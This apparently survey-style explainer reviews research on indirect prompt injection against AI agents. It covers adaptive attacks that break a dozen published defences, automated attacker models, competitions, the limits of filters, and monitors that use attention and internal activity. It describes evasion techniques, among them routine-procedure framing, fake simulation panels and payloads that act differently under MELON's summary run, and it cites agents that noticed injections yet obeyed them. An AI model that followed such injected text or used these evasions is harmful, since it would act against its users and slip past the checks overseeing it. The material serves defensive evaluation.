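The researchers tested three detectors: a classifier made by the company Protect AI, a language model asked for a yes or no, and a limit on perplexity. Four other defences changed what the agent read, by warning it about injections, putting delimiters around tool output, repeating the user's request afterwards, or paraphrasing the outside text. The eighth was extra training on attacks that the model had resisted. Zhan and colleagues ran 100 InjecAgent cases on agents built from two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. (Two of the defences didn't suit the Llama agent.)

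The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defence. On the Llama agent, the original injections had worked only 9% of the time with no defence, so the added strings made the attacks more effective than the originals had been even without a defence. Protect AI's classifier flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the revised ones for the Vicuna agent and 10% for the Llama agent. The perplexity limit caught 65% of strings from the ordinary method because they were gibberish. When the researchers switched to a method that chooses tokens from left to right and favours readable text, detection fell to 1%.

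These attackers had an unusual amount of access, since they could see the weights and prompts of both the agent and the detector. The researchers also attacked only one defence at a time. The strings controlled only the agent's first step. Attacks that needed a single harmful action succeeded about 90% of the time on average, but stealing data took two steps, and those attacks succeeded on average 68% of the time on Vicuna and 57% on Llama.

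Gradient attacks also take a lot of computation. A standard run uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce 20 tokens, according to Nasr and colleagues. They consider the method unreliable for language models and used it on only one of the defences they tested.

### Twelve defences against a well-funded attacker

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and presented the work at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, however much effort that took, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to work.

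The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model with no safety training. It proposed a payload, received the target's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on the same case, the program adjusted the attacker's weights to make the choices from the better sessions more likely. The attacker's input also included the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

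In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated eight new payloads at a time from a selection of earlier ones and their results. A critic model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, and the search stopped at 800 queries. Lee and colleagues used a similar design to search for fragments. The table shows the share of test cases in which an attack eventually succeeded, except for Data Sentinel, which needed a different measure.

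| Type | Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
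| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 90% |
| Filter | Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Classifies text, with fewer false alarms intended | 71% |
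| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 95% |

Attacks on 10 of the 12 defences succeeded at least 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences were tested on different benchmarks and models, so the table doesn't rank them.

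The two secret-knowledge defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool output. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the tool output probably caused it, so MELON reports an injection. The attacker's search had a 76% success rate on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about MELON, because some payloads happened to work only in the normal run. With a full description of MELON, the attacker wrote payloads with instructions to behave differently when the task was a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

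### What the search did to filters

The filter results cover several agents, two of which are shown in the table. The "fixed attack" is AgentDojo's standard payload. The median number of queries includes only successful searches.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini: search | Gemini: median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | GPT-5 Mini: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
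| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |

With Gemini, the filters mostly slowed the attacker down. The median attack took 13 queries with no filter and between 21 and 46 with one. PIGuard was the only filter that stopped a sizeable share of attacks on both models, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. With Prompt Guard 2, Gemini still completed 72%, so Nasr and colleagues' own figures don't support their statement that all the filters substantially reduced usefulness.

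The researchers left out some cases for Protect AI's filter because it had removed the secret the attacker was trying to steal. The 81% for GPT-5 Mini behind that filter therefore doesn't mean the filter helped the attacker.

The search received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, which made it easier to revise the payloads. Those that got through were often unremarkable notes about a procedure. Many claimed that the unwanted action was a routine step the agent had to complete before doing what the user asked. In Maya's case, such a note might say that the office files a summary only if it contains the word of the week. The program arrived at this technique, called context manipulation, without specific guidance. It also tried encodings, other languages and fake system messages. On a quick look, the researchers saw no completely new strategy. The search got past the filters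 with new wordings and combinations of known tricks.

### What people added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote payloads for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They found successful attacks for every challenge, including 265 against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON.

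The automated search did about as well as a dedicated competitor but worse than the competitors as a group. The search and the competition had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

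Success rates per submission in open competitions are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the participants as well as the defence. In the Prompt Guard 2 challenge, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without the filter and 23.8% of the time with it. The rate was also higher with the filter for four of the other five models. A filter that blocks text can hardly make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who tried each version and how often they resubmitted attacks that worked.

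### Automated attackers that reuse what they learn

A search for attacks normally starts again for every case, but a trained attacker model can apply what it learned on one set of cases to another. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. *RL-Hammer Autonomous Jailbreak*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's database, reports a 98% success rate against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

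*Heads of Security* (2026) uses RL-Hammer to test a defence. The attacker, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, trains on 310 InjecAgent cases and is then tested on 100 new ones. An attack succeeds if the target's first tool call names the attacker's tool. To train an attacker against GPT-5.6-Luna, the researchers paired Luna with an easier target, the undefended GPT-oss-20b. GPT-oss-20b presumably provides some early successes, since an attacker that always fails has nothing to learn from.

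*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning usually takes tens of thousands of queries and that the trained attacker often does poorly against models it didn't train on. Chen and colleagues report that their method, AutoInject, performs about as well as RL-Hammer with less access and fewer queries, and that many of its payloads work on other models and tasks. On Meta SecAlign 70B, AutoInject succeeded 21.88% of the time, while fixed templates never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with their search. The two tests weren't matched, but the gap illustrates why a low success rate for one adaptive attack doesn't rule out a better one.

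Other programs find attacks without training the attacking model. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker that works without access to its target's internals. Its attacks also worked outside the benchmarks, misleading agents into visiting web addresses the attacker chose. In a workshop paper, *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defences: Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants found the defences' hidden prompts and assumptions, wrote attacks to exploit them, and raised success rates by up to 50–60%. Publishing a defence's code lets other researchers check it, but coding assistants now let attackers without much expertise search that code for weaknesses.

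*Agent Against Agent* describes PIMiner, which keeps a written library of strategies:

1. A router reads short descriptions of the stored strategies and picks the few that best fit the user's task, the attacker's goal and the target model.
2. An attacking model writes a payload, sees whether it worked, and revises it, typically up to ten times. It also receives a summary of what has worked on earlier cases in the same batch.
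3. After the batch, another model studies the results. It adds new strategies, widens those that worked in unexpected places, and records where others failed.

The library is plain text, so a user can build it with an expensive model and then give it to a cheaper one. Wang and colleagues tested the library on held-out cases from AgentDojo and from IPIArena, a benchmark built from a public competition.

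| Target | IPIArena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |

The samples are small. The 42.9% is nine cases out of 21, so one more or one fewer would change it by almost five points. Still, ten queries per case is far fewer than the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed, though the ten don't include the work PIMiner had already done on other models and cases to build its library.

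Jailbreaking methods copied directly have done less well. Chen and colleagues cite Hofer and colleagues (2025) on this and attribute it to a difference in goals. A jailbreak succeeds if the model becomes generally willing to comply, while an injection may have to produce one exact tool call. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) reviewed 78 studies and concluded that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against leading defences. That figure combines tests with different targets, budgets and definitions of success, so it shouldn't be used to predict how any particular product will do.

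### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The IPIArena cases come from a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2%). The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

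To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and write a final reply that concealed the attack. A program checked the agent's tool calls for the action, and a judge model scored the concealment against criteria written for the scenario. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A user who sees only the reply would have no reason to suspect an attack.

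The concealment requirement lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the criteria for the reply, for an overall success rate of 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model.

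Models' scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to how well they resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% of the time on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training affect its resistance more than its general ability does.

The organisers had asked for external filters to be turned off, so the results describe the models rather than complete products. They also disabled extended reasoning for most models. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew which action they had to make the model take. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

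Some attacks were easy to reuse. One user contributed a group of 63 nearly identical payloads that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In them, the user told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel, much like the false test environment in Zenity's attack on Atlas. Blocking one copy of such a template achieves little, because the attacker can adapt it to the next target by changing a few words.

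### Would a real attacker have enough access?

The high success rates come from attackers who had far more information and hundreds of free attempts, so the percentages may overstate how often a stranger who emails Maya would succeed. The stranger can't see her agent's reasoning, her filter's score or, usually, any reply, but can practise elsewhere before emailing her.

An attacker can buy the same product, connect it to an empty mailbox and practise there. Of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, only Model Armor is proprietary, so an attacker can run the other three privately and see every score. The provider of a commercial agent can at least monitor its own service, and could limit queries per account or close accounts that keep sending similar injections. The attacker would then need more accounts or a more efficient method.

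Limiting an attacker's queries helps most when the model is already hard to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks on the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% at the maximum budget. The researchers also tested Gemini Flash 3.6 as a commercial service with its own external defences. With 25 queries per scenario, their search found successful injections in six of 80 scenarios, and a ready-made attack from another toolkit succeeded in two. But a limit of 150 queries would have done little to protect the older models that Nasr and colleagues tested, because the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries.

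Attackers can also avoid a provider's limits by practising on an open model and hoping that the attack transfers. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus transferred better, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model.

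Practising on an open model is therefore a poor way to prepare an attack on the most resistant commercial models. An attacker who practises on a resistant model gets payloads that are useful against almost any model, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found with emails written against Claude. Competitors may have made this pattern look stronger than it is by adapting attacks from one model to another before submitting them.

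All 4,300 LLMail-Inject injections failed against Llama and SecAlign, which suggests that older human-written attacks can also stop working. Some may not have worked in the original challenge either, but a collection of old attacks can't replace practice on the current target.

After practising, the attacker needs the finished payload to work again on Maya's agent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model where they had first succeeded, the success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. So an attack found through hundreds of private attempts could have roughly even odds of working when sent in a single email. The odds would probably be lower in a real mailbox, because the reruns used the same conversation, while Maya's emails and settings would differ.

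### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker who can't practise in private can still send many emails. If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If attempts succeed independently at the competition's 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 95% chance after 600. At the 8.5% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chance is 59% after ten attempts.

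The competition's results suggest that the attempts weren't independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus over 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 20% of the scenarios, or roughly seven, would have withstood 324 attempts, but 24 did. Some of the difference is because participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

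Suppose, as an extreme case, that only the 13 scenarios that fell were vulnerable at all. For the overall rate to stay at 0.5%, attempts on those would have to succeed about 1.4% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of scenario they face would then have these chances:

| Attempts | Every scenario equally vulnerable | Only 13 of 37 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
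| 100 | 39% | 27% |
| 600 | 95% | 35% |

The two assumptions give similar results for a few attempts, but the results diverge widely as attempts increase. Under the second assumption, further attempts are useless once the vulnerable scenarios have been broken. The true figure may well be between the two, because the 24 scenarios that survived one competition may still be breakable.

Attempts are also not independent when an attacker resends the same text, since a prompt that fails once is more likely to fail again. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated the chance of at least one success in ten attempts on a very small open model (1.5 billion parameters). The estimate was over 99% if the attempts were independent, but 93.6% if the attacker resent one prompt. The model was easy to fool as well as small, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about commercial agents.

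If an attacker revises the payload after each failure, later attempts become more likely to succeed than earlier ones. But the attacker needs feedback to do this, and a stranger emailing Maya may not get any. Each failed email also gives her agent another chance to warn her, and she can block the sender.

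## Why do filters that score well in tests miss new attacks?

An attacker who can keep revising a payload will usually get past a filter, but filters also miss many fixed, published attacks. One reason is that classifiers do best on text like their training data, which seldom resembles tool output. Many also react more to alarming wording than to the presence of an instruction. Injections are so rare that developers have to accept missed attacks to avoid too many false alarms. A filter that uses less compute than the agent also can't do every calculation the agent can.

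### Tests that resemble the training data

Developers often choose a classifier by its scores on public benchmarks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined whether those scores predict how well a classifier works inside an agent. Liu ran 15 classifiers on three benchmarks: AgentDojo, τ-bench (simulated customer service for a shop and an airline) and BIPIA (injections placed in emails, tables and answers to programming questions).

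AgentDojo and τ-bench both come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model to collect tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled any output that had changed as injected. For each classifier and benchmark, Liu used the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless texts. The table shows the share of injections that five of the classifiers caught.

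| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

A developer who chose a filter by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Across all the classifiers, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated. Even on the two agent benchmarks, the rankings were only weakly related.

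PIGuard's published training data explains its BIPIA score. The data includes 1,116 BIPIA texts, which are complete emails, tables and programming answers, some containing attacks. The attacks in Liu's main test came from the same source as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of document. None of the test attacks were among those texts, so PIGuard hadn't simply memorised them.

In a second comparison, training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard catch it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool output. Liu put all 62 into product names in τ-bench. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data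 and any of the tests. Its developers had trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses.

Developers can therefore partly fix this problem by training classifiers on the right kind of text. But Liu's detection rates are upper limits, because the tests used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and an attacker could have revised them to evade each classifier.

Unfamiliar text also causes false alarms. In one AgentDojo task, the agent changes a user's password, and the password tool returns a short message confirming the change. PIGuard scores that message 1.00, the highest possible, although it contains no instruction. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. A task fails if the filter blocks any output the task needs, so those false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. This fits the large drop in completed tasks that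 Nasr and colleagues saw when they put PIGuard in front of Gemini.

Tests on ordinary prose wouldn't have revealed how often filters flag harmless tool outputs. Protect AI's second classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. The labelled fields in which tools return data cause some of these false positives. When Liu removed the field names from one set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of detection. But with the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the injections.

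### Alarming words and ordinary instructions

An indirect injection is an instruction where none should be, so a good classifier should rate an instruction as more suspicious inside a document than on its own. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this on Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Some instructions had harmful wording, as in a scam, and others made innocuous requests, such as answering in another language. Biswas presented each instruction alone and inside an ordinary document, and recorded the average score from 0 to 1.

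| Classifier | Innocuous, alone | Innocuous, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An innocuous instruction inside a document is an indirect injection, much like the "marmalade" email, and all three classifiers scored it close to zero. Inside a document, the larger Prompt Guard scored harmful wording about 14 times as high as innocuous wording, so it responded mainly to content. Protect AI's classifier instead scored innocuous instructions higher than harmful ones when they stood alone, but placing the instructions inside a document cut the score to about a seventh.

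To check whether the document had lowered the score just by making the text longer, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with either coherent prose or neutral padding of equal length. At 600 characters, Protect AI's classifier gave an average score of 0.007 with the prose and 0.600 with the padding. Coherent text evidently hid the instruction, and an attacker who writes a normal email around the payload gets this effect without extra effort. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails, which two versions of Prompt Guard barely distinguished, also used ordinary business language.

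Biswas then measured the effect on detection, using thresholds that gave 1% false positives on ordinary prompts. The classifiers missed only 14%, 1% and 8% of jailbreaks. But when an instruction inside a document changed the form of the answer, for example by translating it or replacing words with emoji, they missed 69%, 69% and 97%. Resetting the thresholds to give 1% false positives on the harmless documents raised the miss rates for the same injections to between 96% and 100%, because the attacks and the harmless documents had similar scores.

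The missed attacks also scored very low, so the developer can't solve the problem by sending uncertain cases to a person. Biswas acknowledges that the low thresholds guarantee part of this result, since a missed attack has to score below the threshold and the highest threshold was 0.028. The test is also limited because the documents all came from BIPIA, the instruction was always at the end, and half of the inputs had 19 tokens or fewer, which is far shorter than most emails.

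Liu found a similar weakness with a wider range of detectors. The hardest BIPIA attacks asked the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard had trained on such texts. Of the other classifiers, the best caught 39% of these attacks and the rest caught at most 20%. Liu also gave a general language model the user's request and asked it to judge each text. This judge caught only 1% of the attacks that changed how the model answered the user's question, which would include our "marmalade" email. Liu had asked the judge about unwanted actions, so different instructions might have given a better result.

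Biswas's judge, also a general language model, was much better than the classifiers at ranking the attacks that changed the answer's form, with an AUROC of 0.909. It still missed 80.5% of them at the threshold chosen on ordinary prompts, though in this case a better threshold would help. The judge was also easier to manipulate. When Biswas told it in an added note that the text was safe, the judge missed 31 attacks it had previously caught and caught 10 it had missed. The same note made Protect AI's classifier catch 104 more attacks and the larger Prompt Guard 108 more, because it resembled an attack, so an attacker can't rely on this trick to get past a judge and a classifier together.

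### A hundred injections in a million tool outputs

Even a classifier trained on the right data has to find a few attacks among many harmless texts. Suppose a company's agents read one million tool outputs, of which 100 contain injections. A filter that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs will raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is real.

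In general, if *π* is the share of texts that contain injections, *t* the share of injections caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

When *π* is as small as one in 10,000, *f* must be about as small for half of all alarms to be real. Raising the threshold reduces *f* but also reduces *t*. How fast *t* falls depends on the classifier. The detection rates in this table after the first row are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

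| False-positive rate | Injections caught | Injections missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 80 | 10 | 67% |

If this company wants most of its alarms to be real, it has to let through more than half of the injections. If it keeps the 1% false-alarm rate, it has to review 10,000 alarms or let the filter block 10,000 harmless outputs automatically. Automatic blocking would damage more than 1% of the agents' work, because an agent that reads ten outputs per task has about a 10% chance of losing at least one, assuming the false alarms are independent. Google's scan of the web for injections also produced false alarms.

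A small test can't show whether a filter is good enough for this job. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a developer needs to test roughly 30,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs in Liu's test, but that result is consistent with a true rate of almost 0.9%, or nearly 9,000 false alarms per million harmless outputs. On τ-bench, at the same default threshold, it flagged 0.7% of 1,533 harmless outputs.

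Some common measures hide missed attacks. A filter that never flags anything would be right about 99.99% of the million outputs. Calibration error, which measures how far a classifier's scores are from the true frequencies, can hide them too. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 10% of the texts scoring 0.1 are attacks. Biswas proves that confidently missing *m* attacks among *N* texts adds at most *m*/*N* to the overall error, so missing all 100 attacks in the company's case would add no more than 0.0001. On BIPIA's scam and misinformation attacks, the larger Prompt Guard had an overall calibration error of 0.062, which looks acceptable, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone.

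### What a cheaper filter can't compute

Better training and larger tests would reduce all these problems, but there is a mathematical limit to what filters can guarantee. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

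The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. One well-known design makes the solver start with a number *x* and square it *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number *N*. The result is the remainder of

*x*^(2^*t*)

when divided by *N*. The maker chose *N* by multiplying two large primes, and anyone who knows those primes can take a shortcut. Everybody else, as far as mathematicians know, has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

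The attack in the proof then works roughly like this:

1. The attacker seals a harmful instruction in a puzzle, which takes little time.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle in the choice of words in an ordinary-looking message. This needs a setting where people send many different innocent messages, so that no particular wording stands out.
3. The filter reads the message. It can't tell the message from an innocent one without opening the puzzle, and it has to give its answer long before it could do that.
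4. The model recovers the puzzle from the words, spends the time needed to open it, and follows the instruction.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved. Ball and colleagues also give two versions with weaker assumptions. These rule out even filters with far more computing time, but the model must either share a secret key with the attacker or have a public key that the attacker can use. Another version covers filters that check what the model writes. It shows that a model can produce answers that have harmful consequences but that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones.

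Adversa AI's attack on Grok used a much milder form of the same mismatch, since a filter could have read the text by running Grok's decryption program. With a time-lock puzzle, the filter would need as much computation as the agent to read the text. If the agent solved the puzzle in a code sandbox, the developer might still catch the instruction by filtering the sandbox's output, and a time limit on the sandbox might keep the agent from solving it. Neither defense works in the proof, because the model does the whole calculation internally.

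Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof and say that its behaviour may be contrived, since no real model has to recover puzzles from word choices and obey what it finds. They still conclude that filtering harmful inputs without access to the model's internals is impossible in principle. They point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses once considered artificial, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts. But the theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every model. A filter that uses little compute might still work well for a particular model and the attacks that model actually faces.

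The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer who had such a filter could use it instead of the untrusted model, and would still need to make sure the filter was safe. That objection matters less for prompt injection, where the developer usually trusts the model but not the text it reads. A second copy of the model can be a useful filter if it has no tools and only judges the first copy's actions, although this could double the cost.

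The other option the theorem leaves open is to examine the model's internals. Developers have tried this, as well as filters that use more computation on fewer passages.

### Tracing an action back to its source

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs when the agent proposes an action and searches for the text that caused it. A separate open model processes the user's request, everything the agent has read and the proposed action. The monitor uses that model's attention weights, which measure how strongly it connects each part of the action to each earlier token, to estimate which passages mattered most. It keeps the top three, each about 210 tokens long.

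A small language model, which also has the user's request and the proposed action, then checks those passages against written rules about what counts as an injection. It gives a short reason for its decision and quotes any injected instruction it finds, which would help a developer remove the right email.

On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. A version that read the whole context instead of selected passages did almost as well, so most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the rules and the model applying them. Selecting passages made more difference in a code-completion test, where it reduced the success rate of one attack from 10% to 3%.

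AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often need to follow helpful instructions in outside content, was harder. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its ordinary tasks. In one false alarm, the user wanted to buy pencils, and a friend sent her a genuine email asking her to buy a light bulb through the friend's account. The monitor flagged the email as an injection, though many people would probably find it suspicious too.

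The rules can also be too permissive. One treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named. Maya asked for a summary of today's email, so the monitor could classify the "marmalade" sentence as harmless under that rule. AgentWatcher might have an advantage against fragmented injections, because three passages would be enough to include two fragments and a reconstruction cue, but nobody has tested this.

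Wang and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on the code-completion test. They added notes meant to mislead the monitor, such as a false definition of prompt injection, and ran two automated searches that scored attacks by their effect on both the monitor and the main model. The attacks succeeded 21–60% of the time without AgentWatcher and 3–9% with it. These results are encouraging, but the test didn't involve an agent with tools, and none of the attacks was designed specifically to make AgentWatcher select the wrong passages.

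Each check took 8.2 seconds, so checking a million actions would take one graphics processor about 95 days. The researchers suggest checking only risky actions, such as running commands or using passwords, but this would miss the "marmalade" attack.

### Reading the model's internal activity

PVDetector takes its evidence from inside the model. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, designed it for agents with a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about recipes. The developer prepares 30 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair outside the agent's purpose and one within it. For each layer of the model, let **h**⁺ᵢ and **h**⁻ᵢ be the internal activity after the model reads the forbidden and permitted requests in pair *i*. The average difference gives a direction associated with breaking the agent's rules:

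**v** = (1/*N*) Σ (**h**⁺ᵢ − **h**⁻ᵢ).

For a new request *x*, the score is how far its activity **h**(*x*) lies along that direction:

*s*(*x*) = **h**(*x*) · **v** / ‖**v**‖.

PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that best separate the pairs and flags the request if the total is above a threshold. The idea is that an attack can make the model comply without removing all internal signs that the request is not allowed. The check needs no second model and took about a tenth of a second.

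In the main tests on the recipe agent, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of attacks, with false-positive rates between 0.34% and 2.68%. But a direction taken from one agent didn't always work as well on another. When PVDetector used a direction from a travel-planning agent to protect the recipe agent, it missed 26.67% of one type of attack.

The researchers also tested an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the model and the detector. It used gradients to try to lower PVDetector's score while making the agent comply. PVDetector caught all 50 attempts. The attack had extensive access, but the test was narrow because it didn't include the searches and human attackers that worked best for Nasr and colleagues.

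The attacker in these tests was also the user, typing requests that the agent wasn't supposed to answer. Maya's agent has a much broader job, and an attacker can plant an email that requests something well within that job. A stray word in a summary isn't off-topic in the way a question about recycling is for a recipe agent, so the results are weak evidence about indirect injection.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five other internal methods on injections in outside content. They tested 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and sorted the attacks by whether the model had followed them. The table shows how well each method separated those attacks from 1,000 harmless texts, measured by AUROC.

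| Method | What it looks for | Qwen: attack worked | Qwen: attack failed | Gemma: attack worked | Gemma: attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the agent has met an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | Text that registers as a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
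| J-lens | Concepts that the model might go on to express | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Signs that the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best at detecting attacks that worked, though the role probe, adapted from the work of Ye and colleagues, did reasonably well. Attention Tracker probably did best because a model has to use the attacker's text to follow it, so the model's attention shifts when the attack succeeds. PIShield mostly detects that an injection is present, and it did better on attacks that the model didn't follow. On Gemma, PIShield had the highest AUROC over all attacks, but Attention Tracker was better on the ones that could have done damage. A developer who tested only with attacks that the model doesn't follow could choose the wrong detector.

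A model can also register an attack internally and carry it out anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues that examined 634 agent turns in which an exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of those turns, the model wrote that it had noticed the risk but took no defensive action. This is a good reason to have a separate detector that can stop the agent.

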